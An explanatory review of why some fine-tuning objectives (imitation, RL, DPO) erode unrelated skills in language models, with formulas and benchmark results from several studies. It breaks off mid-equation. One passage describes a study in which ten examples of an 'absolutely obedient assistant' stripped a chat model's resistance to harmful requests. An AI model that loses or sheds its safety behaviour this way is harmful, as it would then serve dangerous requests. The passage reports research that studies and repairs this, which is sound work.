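# Why some fine-tuning objectives damage unrelated skills and others do not

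## What counts as damage to an unrelated skill?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to make a model answer questions, solve mathematics problems, write code or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same network that the model's other abilities depend on, and it sometimes lowers scores on tasks that the new data didn't cover. For example, a model fine-tuned on chemistry questions may get worse at programming, or it may stay just as good. The outcome seems to depend a good deal on the training objective, which is the quantity that the training procedure tries to increase or decrease.

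Losing old abilities while learning new ones is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. The term goes back to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who in 1989 described a small neural network that learned the 17 single-digit addition sums containing a one, and then the 17 containing a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn new partners for old word pairs also forget the old pairs, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen, and soon after them Roger Ratcliff, suspected that networks forget because they store everything they learn in one shared set of weights (the network's adjustable numbers), which is also what lets them generalise. Researchers now use the term for losses of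 a few percentage points as well as for total collapse, so it is hard to tell from the term alone how bad the damage is.

### The model as a policy

A language model takes a text, the prompt $x$, and assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. It works through the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the parts:

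$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. On this view, a model has a skill if it assigns high probability to good answers to some class of prompts, and fine-tuning damages the skill if it moves probability away from those answers.

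Pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in web-scale text, so a pretrained model continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about state governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops. Many experiments on forgetting start from a model that has already been through this kind of instruction training. "Original model" therefore means the model just before the fine-tuning under study, whatever its earlier training.

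### The training objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, trains the model to reproduce answers from an outside source $\pi_\beta$, which may be human writers or another model. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Training samples a prompt and its answer from the dataset $D$ and changes the weights to make that answer more probable. An answer that already has a probability of 0.5 under the model adds 0.69 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so text the model would hardly ever have written weighs heavily in the total.

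Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write its loss in a form that makes the comparison easy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The answer $y$ now comes from $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, and each answer is weighted by its advantage $A$, which is its reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It differentiates only the log-probability, not the sampling. Answers sampled from the current model during training are on-policy data, while text from elsewhere, or from an earlier version of the model, is off-policy. Lambert notes, however, that work on human preferences often counts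 text from the checkpoint where training began as on-policy too.

GRPO, a popular RL algorithm, samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the model samples four answers, and the one correct answer earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward produces no update from that prompt.

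Rewards come from two main sources. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by matching the final number or running the code against tests. In either case developers may add a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, and the quantity to maximise becomes

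$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second measures distance from the original model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the original. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the distance penalty, partly because automatic checks are harder to exploit than a learned reward.

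Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. It takes pairs of a better answer $y_c$ and a worse answer $y_r$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains on the worse one, each measured against the original model. Only the gap counts. Lambert points out that both answers can become less probable as long as the worse one falls further, and the probability they give up must then go to text that appears in neither.

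### KL divergence and its two orders

The distance in the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

Suppose the original model gives a prompt's two possible answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the tuned model gives them 0.5 each. With the original model first, the divergence is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With the tuned model first, it is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.22 nats. The difference between the two orders grows quickly when the original model rarely gave one of the answers. If the original probabilities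 are 0.99 and 0.01, the same tuned model has a divergence of 0.64 nats in the first order and 1.61 in the second. The RL penalty puts the tuned model first, which heavily penalizes producing what the original model would almost never have produced, whereas putting the original model first heavily penalizes abandoning what it often produced.

The names for the two orders are a trap. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the original model with the tuned one, and "forward KL" in their paper is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compare an ideal model $\pi^*$ with the one in training, so that their "forward KL" is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. For imitation the ideal model is the source of the training answers, and the SFT loss equals this divergence plus a constant. For RL with a KL penalty, the ideal model is the original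 one with its probabilities tilted towards reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the two-answer example, suppose that only the second answer earns a reward of 1. With $\beta$ at about 0.72 the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 4, which lifts 0.2 to 0.8, and the ideal model is exactly the one that answers 0.5/0.5. A smaller $\beta$ would carry it further from the original.

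"Forward KL" and "reverse KL" do not always refer to the same pair of distributions. Imitation minimises what Chen and colleagues call "forward KL". Shenfeld and colleagues use the same term for a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, so a reader who confuses the two could wrongly conclude that imitation keeps a model near its starting point. Lambert uses "reverse KL" for the penalty against the original model in one chapter section and for the divergence from the ideal model in another. Writers can avoid this ambiguity only by naming both distributions and giving their order.

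Drift is the KL divergence between the answers of the original and the tuned model. Its value depends on the order in which the two models are compared. It also depends on the prompts, since a model may answer chemistry questions quite differently after training and still write the same poems. Shenfeld and colleagues measure drift on prompts from the new task and propose a law that links it to forgetting on old tasks.

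### Target gain and off-target loss

Two numbers describe what a fine-tuning run has done. Write $\mathcal{A}(\pi, T)$ for the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $T$. The target gain is the rise in accuracy on the task trained for, and the off-target loss is the average fall on $M$ other tasks $T'_1, \dots, T'_M$:

$$\Delta_g = \mathcal{A}(\pi_\theta, T) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, T), \qquad \Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0, T'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_\theta, T'_j)\right]$$

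These definitions come from Chen and colleagues, who call the second quantity the non-target tasks drop. A positive off-target loss means damage, while a negative one means the other skills improved on average, which sometimes happens.

Four benchmarks turn up again and again among the tasks:

- IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from 25 types of instruction and about 500 prompts.
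- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions.
- HumanEval tests basic programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced its 164 hand-written problems, each with unit tests that the model's code must pass.
- LiveCodeBench tests harder programming on dated contest problems, which Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected so that evaluators can keep to problems newer than a model's training data.

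The measured damage depends on which tasks are tested. Shenfeld and colleagues average over six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, knowledge, instructions and code. Chen and colleagues include two safety tests, on the grounds that fine-tuning often erodes safety. The average loss will tend to be larger when the tests cover more fragile skills, so off-target losses from different papers are not directly comparable, even when the papers define damage the same way. Small losses may also be noise. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, and a fall of two or three points on that benchmark alone is weak evidence of damage.

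An average can also hide damage. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. If a model loses 100 correct answers out of 1,000 and gains 100 different ones, its off-target loss is zero. They separately count the items that go from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, and those that go from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer. The fall in accuracy is the share of items forgotten minus the share gained.

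Guessing complicates the count. A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions, once before training and once after, will appear to have forgotten nearly 19% of them (a quarter right the first time, three quarters of those wrong the second). Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the number of flips that luck would produce. For questions with $k$ options and average accuracies $\bar a^{\text{pre}}$ and $\bar a^{\text{post}}$, they estimate it as

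$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - \bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\left(1 - \bar a^{\text{post}}\right)$$

The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks evenly among all the options, and that its guesses before and after fine-tuning are independent. A model that can rule out two of the four options does neither, so the corrected figure is only an estimate. It also does not show that the model has lost knowledge. For example, Harmon and colleagues describe programming models that answer a plain question about a president and then append code, which makes the answer hard for a scoring program to extract. Most comparisons of training objectives still report plain averages, and off-target loss remains the working measure of damage.

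We cannot rank objectives by off-target loss alone, however, because that loss also depends on how far training has gone. Stopping after one step would preserve nearly every old skill but barely improve the target skill. Suppose imitation gains 20 points on the target skill and loses 6 elsewhere, while RL gains 8 and loses 1. RL may be less damaging, or imitation might also have lost only 1 point if training had stopped at a gain of 8. To tell which is true, we have to compare the methods at equal target gain.

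Shenfeld and colleagues compare two fine-tuning methods by training dozens of models with each, varying settings such as the learning rate. They plot every run as a point, with new-task performance on one axis and old-task performance on the other. For each method, they keep only the runs that no other run beats on one axis without doing worse on the other. These runs form the method's Pareto frontier, the curve of its best available trade-offs. At any level of new-task performance that both methods reach, the gap between the two curves is the difference in damage.

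The procedure is fair only if the search over settings was fair. A method will look worse than it is if nobody tried its good settings, and picking the best of many noisy scores makes both curves look better than they should. A frontier also shows what a method can do when carefully tuned, which may differ noticeably from what a single run with default settings will do. Chen and colleagues mostly report the gain and loss of each run side by side instead. This takes less compute, but readers have to notice for themselves when the gains are unequal.

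### The candidate explanations

Researchers have offered at least six explanations of why some runs lose more than others at the same gain. The first is that old skills suffer more the further the tuned model's answers drift from the original's. The second is that off-policy text raises the probability of answers the model would not have written. The third is that a model trained to maximize a reward may get worse at whatever the reward leaves out. The "alignment tax", a loss of other skills through training a model to be helpful and harmless, is often described this way. The fourth and oldest is McCloskey and Cohen's idea of interference, in which the new task changes weights or internal features that an old task also needs. The fifth is that the updates are too large or too many, and the sixth is that the training data contain too little of the old material. Several of these could hold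 at once. For example, unfamiliar text may well cause large updates, which in turn cause interference.

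## Which skills get worse, and by how much?

Fine-tuning can leave a model's general knowledge intact and still considerably damage other skills, so popular benchmarks can miss the damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, on legal data. Its scores on IFEval and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by less than 1%, while its score on multilingual tests fell by 16.4%.

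### Losses across three model families

CapTrack is a collection of 28 existing benchmarks, some of which Thede and colleagues adapted. It covers what a model can do when prompted well (knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning, other languages), what it does by default (answer length, refusals) and how reliably it follows instructions (output formats, tool calls, commitments made earlier in a conversation). Each result is the percentage change from the original model's score, so falls from 80 to 72 and from 40 to 36 both count as −10%. The same loss in points is therefore a larger percentage drop for a model that started lower.

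The seven models had 4 to 80 billion parameters and came from Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. All had already been through instruction training. For both law and medicine, one copy of each model was trained with SFT on 60,000 examples, a second with DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, and a third with SFT followed by DPO. At least half of the training data was general, to help protect existing skills.

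SFT did more damage than DPO in both fields. The two methods had used different amounts of data and different learning rates, so Thede and colleagues also ran a control that matched the number of examples, mix of fields, learning rate and batch size. The average change was −12.66% after SFT and about −2.7% after DPO.

In the main runs, the seven models improved on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by an average of 4.3% with DPO and 2.3% with SFT. This suggests that DPO did not preserve old skills simply by teaching the models less. The medical results are too erratic to settle the question. For example, on a test of classifying health advice, SFT raised one Llama model's score by 140% and lowered the other's by 34%.

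The losses from SFT differed greatly between skills and between families. These are the changes after SFT on the legal data, averaged over model sizes:

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the expected content | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Answer length | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
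| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Mathematics and code account for most of the loss in the first row. The small and medium models lost the most in mathematics, and DPO after SFT partly repaired those losses. Its effect on code was less consistent. DPO also reduced Llama's drop in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%.

Multilingual ability was the most fragile of the underlying skills. In the Llama models, it fell by up to 29.4% after SFT and by around 9% even after DPO. It also declined in the Qwen models, despite their stability in the table, while Gemma was largely unaffected. The ability to answer from a supplied passage and to work with very long documents changed little in any model family.

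The largest changes were in the models' habits more than their abilities. Llama and Gemma models wrote much shorter and plainer answers after SFT, which may suit a law firm. In another test, Thede and colleagues cut off the end of each prompt so that the question was missing, and Gemma models attempted an answer 54.9% less often than before. Refusing such a prompt is arguably sensible. The −12.66% average includes these changes, so it overstates how much ability the models lost.

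It is hard to say why the Qwen models degraded less, because their makers do not disclose all of the earlier training, and the same drop is a smaller percentage of a higher starting score. Size did not explain the difference either. Larger models did not consistently degrade less, except at citing sources correctly, where the small ones lost most.

Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO on three medium-sized models, with about 41,000 legal examples and a learned reward. The average loss was around 4%, close to DPO's, although the Llama model lost more than the others in instruction following and output format. The test used one model per family and a single reward, so it is only a first indication of how RL compares.

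### Three attempts to prevent the losses

The narrowness of legal text cannot be the main cause of the damage in these runs. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with an equally large sample of Tülu 3, an open collection of general training data, the losses did not consistently shrink. The models did slightly worse at mathematics and reasoning than those trained on the legal mixture, but handled rephrased questions better. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also helped some skills and hurt others.

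Their second remedy was model merging, which combines the weights of the original and the tuned model. The third was LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, whose rank limits how complex the change can be. Both reduced the damage but left the model with less legal skill. Giving the tuned model more weight in the merge, or raising the LoRA rank or learning rate, improved legal performance but worsened the losses elsewhere. Merging after SFT and then applying DPO recovered part of the legal skill and kept part of the protection.

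Merging can also fail outright. Harmon and colleagues merged OpenThinker3-7B, a model trained to imitate long reasoning, with the Qwen model it came from. The merged model often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Merging an earlier model, OpenThinker-7B, in the same way brought a small improvement. They suspect that OpenThinker3-7B's weights had moved unusually far from the original ones, so weights halfway between the two would make a poor model.

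### The same mathematics questions, by imitation and by RL

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that get better at mathematics also get better at other things. They first tested more than 20 published models on twelve benchmarks. For each model, they divided the average relative gain on non-mathematical tests by the relative gain in mathematics, and called the result a transferability index. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions in a conversation, all nine SFT models in their main comparison had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one.

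This evidence against imitation is weaker than it looks because the two groups started from different kinds of model. All six RL models started from pretrained models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned ones, which had more instruction-following ability to lose. For example, OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on IFEval through SFT, while SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4 to 48.4 through RL, so the two ended up almost equally good at following instructions.

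The index is also unreliable when scores start near zero. The RL model with the highest index, at 1.5 billion parameters, ranks first because its score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 on CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage) and from 1.1 to 2.1 on HaluEval (spotting made-up content). Its IFEval score fell.

The controlled experiment is more informative. Huan and colleagues started with one pretrained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write solutions and kept those that reached the correct answer. They trained two SFT versions, one on solutions with long "thinking" passages and one on solutions without them. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

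| Benchmark | Tests | Original | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
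| IFEval | instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA | conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL gained slightly more in mathematics than the better of the two SFT versions, so it did not do less damage because it learned less. SFT with thinking lost 27 points on IFEval and 8 on LiveCodeBench, while RL lost nothing on any of the eight other tests. Chen and colleagues also found that RL did less damage than SFT in their own experiments.

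The table also demonstrates how an average can mislead. Over the eight non-mathematical tests, SFT with thinking has an off-target loss of only 4.7 points, because ACPBench rose by 58. Without ACPBench the loss is 13.6 points. (The paper's own averages need care as well: it gives 60.0 for RL on GPQA, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA, whose scores in fact average 51.0.)

For a second comparison, Huan and colleagues used SFT to train the same base model on 232,000 questions from a wider range of subjects, including chemistry and business. They compared the resulting model with General-Reasoner, an existing RL model. IFEval scores fell to 31.7 with SFT and rose to 72.0 with RL. But RL did not prevent every loss, as scores on MC-TACO fell sharply with both methods, to 49.4 with SFT and 51.2 with RL.

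One weakness of the main experiment is that its SFT learning rate was 50 times its RL learning rate. Optimisers respond differently to the two losses, and SFT commonly uses a larger rate, but with a gap this large, the damage could have come from the objective or the size of the steps. Huan and colleagues did not search for the SFT setting with the best trade-off.

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each tuned model had shifted from the original. For SFT without thinking, the KL divergence between the original and tuned models' token probabilities was 0.372 on MATH500 prompts and 0.283 on IFEval prompts, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for RL. They do not state the direction of the divergence. They then had each tuned model write answers and checked how highly the original model ranked each token. The average shift in rank was 10.6 places for the same SFT model and 0.98 for RL.

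To measure changes in the internal representations, the researchers reduced the activity in each layer to its two main directions of variation and calculated how far the centre had moved. On mathematics, the shift was 8.5 for RL and about 20 for either SFT version. On tests that need little reasoning, it was 36.9 for RL, 38.2 for SFT with thinking and 113.7 for SFT without. The shifts on these low-reasoning tests match the damage poorly. RL and SFT with thinking moved almost equally far, but RL kept its IFEval score while SFT with thinking lost 27 points. SFT without thinking moved about three times as far as SFT with thinking, but the two did equally badly on IFEval.

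In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) used models trained in much the same way and wrote separate tests for five reasoning skills: calculation, listing all cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. SFT models tended to improve sharply at one or two of these, often calculation or finding errors, and to fall below the original model at simulation and listing cases. RL models improved more evenly. An overall reasoning score can therefore rise while some of the skills it depends on get worse.

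### Lost abilities or changed answer formats?

The lowest SFT scores in the table are doubtful measures of skill. HaluEval questions require a yes-or-no judgement, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. A score of 2.3 means that most answers were not in a form the scoring program accepted. The original model's score of 35.7 is also worse than guessing.

Qwen's own instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B makes the point more directly, because users can switch its thinking on or off. Huan and colleagues tested it both ways:

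| | CoQA | HaluEval | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 2.6 | 5.5 | 42.9 | 81.0 |
| Thinking off | 44.1 | 70.7 | 90.5 | 51.8 |

The weights are identical in both rows, so the model cannot have forgotten anything between them. With thinking on, its scores on the first three tests almost match those of the SFT version trained on thinking, most likely because the scoring program treats the thinking passage as part of the answer. The near-zero results on CoQA and HaluEval are therefore very weak evidence that SFT destroyed an ability. RL's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 on CoQA may also mostly reflect a better fit to the expected format.

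Thinking passages explain only part of the damage. The SFT version trained without them did about as badly on all three tests, perhaps because it had learned to treat every request as a mathematics problem. On LiveCodeBench, thinking raises Qwen3-14B's score by 29 points, but the SFT version that had learned to think lost 8, which also suggests that format is not the only cause.

A change of format can still harm the user. One prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The RL model repeated the request and wrote the email. The SFT model began "Okay, so I need to write an email" and repeated itself for thousands of tokens without producing one, though it presumably still had the ability.

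### Questions lost and questions gained

Harmon and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using multiple-choice questions and telling each model exactly how to write its answer. They applied their count of forgotten and gained questions, corrected for guessing, to almost 30 models on twelve benchmarks. A selection of their totals, in percentages of questions:

| Model | Training | Forgotten | Gained |
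|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on reasoning | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| QwQ-32B | RL for reasoning | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| s1.1-7B | SFT on a small reasoning set | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | SFT on code reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 8B | SFT on mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B | RL for reasoning | 1.3 | 1.4 |

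Instruction tuning hardly changed Qwen2.5-14B's overall accuracy, but about one answer in six changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The balance of losses and gains depended on the skill tested. In mathematics the model lost 6.2% and gained 17.8%, while in a group of general knowledge and reading tests it lost 23.4% and gained 5.1%.

Reasoning training produced the same pattern more strongly. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gained 35.0% of mathematics questions and forgot 3.3%. In the group that Harmon and colleagues call culture, it forgot 29.0% and gained 2.8%. That group has only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, which is too few to conclude that reasoning training erases cultural knowledge in general.

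INTELLECT-2's training caused almost no forgetting and almost no improvement. In mathematics, the sort of subject the training was meant to improve, the model lost 0.9% and gained 0.9%.

Answer format affects how many questions count as forgotten. Harmon and colleagues noticed that code-reasoning models sometimes answered with a number when the instructions asked for a letter. OpenMath2 forgot 17.1% of the mathematics questions even though it was trained on mathematics, which suggests that it no longer handled multiple-choice tests well.

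Some models appear in both studies, which shows how the results depend on the tests used. By the count of right and wrong answers, s1.1-7B gained slightly more than it lost. In the audit by Huan and colleagues, its score fell from 80.0 to 40.2 on IFEval and from 32.9 to 10.7 on LiveCodeBench. The model could still pick the right option when told exactly how to answer, but it had become much worse at following varied instructions and writing programs.

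### Fragile skills, robust skills and open disagreements

The most fragile skills are those that depend on how a model answers. Instruction following, output format and answer length all changed sharply under imitation training, in models from several makers. Multilingual ability was also fragile, although only Thede and colleagues tested it thoroughly. In their runs, models remained good at answering from a supplied passage and handling long documents. Mathematics and logic usually improved after reasoning training, but mathematics got worse when the training was on law, so it is not a robust skill in itself.

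Code falls in between. Coding performance got worse after SFT on mathematics alone, but the LiveCodeBench score rose from 32.9 to 55.6 for OpenThinker2-7B, which was trained by SFT on a broader mix. Models mostly kept their recall of facts, with losses concentrated in a few areas.

Findings differ on whether the objective matters. Harmon and colleagues found that SFT and RL had such similar effects that they reported them together, and the two 32-billion-parameter models in their table, R1-Distill-Qwen and QwQ, scored almost the same. Huan and colleagues found a wide gap between SFT and RL. Their controlled experiment deserves more weight, since published models differ in data and much else besides the objective. Multiple-choice questions with strict instructions would also miss much of the damage to instruction following. But in the audit, the RL model DAPO-Qwen-32B fell from 83.8 to 59.8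 on IFEval while improving greatly at mathematics, a clear exception to the rule that RL is harmless.

The two groups also disagree about the effect of model size. Harmon and colleagues usually saw less forgetting in larger models. In the s1.1 family, for example, it fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. The audit figures for that family show the same pattern, with the larger model gaining 9 points on LiveCodeBench and the smaller one losing 22. Thede and colleagues saw no such trend, but they would have had trouble detecting one because they had only two or three sizes per family and their large Qwen model has a different architecture from the smaller ones.

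Harmon and colleagues suspect that narrow training on code or mathematics explains their worst cases, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent benefit from general data. Both may be right, because a legal data set still contains questions, summaries and arguments in ordinary prose, but a model trained only on worked solutions or programs may well stop answering in any other way.

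## Is the skill erased, or only hidden for a time?

A model that scores lower on a skill after fine-tuning may have lost the skill for good. It may also still have the skill but no longer use it in response to an ordinary prompt. Or the researchers may have tested it during a temporary dip, which more training on the same new data would have ended. A single score can't tell these cases apart, but further tests can:

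| Case | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden skill | Change the prompt, or retrain briefly on some old examples and test on others | The score returns |
| Temporary dip | Continue training on the new data and test at intervals | The score returns without any old data |
| Erased skill | Try all of these | The score stays low |

Erasure is the hardest case to establish, because a failed recovery may only mean that nobody found the right prompt.

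### Recovery by prompting

The easiest test is to change the prompt. This doesn't alter the weights, so if the skill comes back, the weights must still have contained it. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. In such cases, fine-tuning has changed which skill a prompt triggers, and theories that explain forgetting by overwritten knowledge don't apply.

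A skill that is hidden at first may still disappear later. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), researchers pretrained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, deleted some of its rules, and fine-tuned the models on sequences from the reduced grammar. The models quickly stopped using the deleted rules in their own output, but they could still use them in context to predict which continuations were allowed. This ability faded only after much longer fine-tuning.

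### Recovery by brief retraining

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, coined the term "spurious forgetting" for a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in place. They first noticed it in safety training. LLaMa-2-7B-Chat resisted every attack in a set of harmful requests, but after ten passes over ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant, it resisted none. They then trained it on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals from the original model, and it again resisted about 99% of the attacks.

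Ten refusals seem unlikely to teach a model from scratch which requests are dangerous. But the score counts only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also do well.

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues used facts that the model couldn't have guessed. They pretrained it on statements about 100,000 invented people, including their birthdays, universities and employers. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, and finally trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

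To find out how much the model had retained, the researchers retrained copies of it from different points in training. Each copy trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) on half of the old questions and was tested on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100% and the copy from the end of training scored 96%, so almost none of the original drop was a loss of knowledge.

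Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", their term for the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. (The term does not refer to human values.) The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same subspace as the earlier question-and-answer training, and in a direction that raised the loss on the old questions, so they appear to have undone that training. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially in the layers closest to the input.

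This led them to try freezing the lowest layers, so that training could not change those layers. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on the old questions at 11%. Freezing the lowest seven layers and stopping training once accuracy on the new questions passed 99% left it at 44%. Four established methods for reducing forgetting reached at most 23% with comparable accuracy on the new questions, while mixing in 20% of the old data gave 77%.

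Freezing the lower layers is useful when no old data is available, but it left more than half of the facts out of reach, even though brief retraining could recover nearly all of them. So changes in those layers can't be the whole cause of the loss. Freezing also makes it harder to learn unfamiliar material. In the obedient-assistant experiment, freezing six layers cut the success rate of attacks from 99.8% to 1.2%. But when a model was taught new facts in sequence, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62% to 51%, while freezing only one layer, after the first batch of facts, raised it to 71%.

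### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues found a case in which hidden facts came back without new prompts or old data. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute, such as birthplace, into two halves, one for each group. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

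In a version with the same kinds of layers as ordinary language models, recall of the A facts fell to 53% by step 30. It then rose to 93%, although the A facts never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly to 75%. Recall of the B facts barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts did not collapse and was still 94% after 1,000 steps.

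The A facts were clearly still in the model when recall was lowest. For 97% of them, the model ranked the correct answer above every other answer from A's half, but it often ranked answers from B's half higher still. In a simpler transformer without feed-forward layers, recall fell to 12%, yet the correct answer still ranked first within A's half for 86% of the facts.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a small model of memory. It stores each fact $i$ under a key, a vector that stands for the question:

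$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

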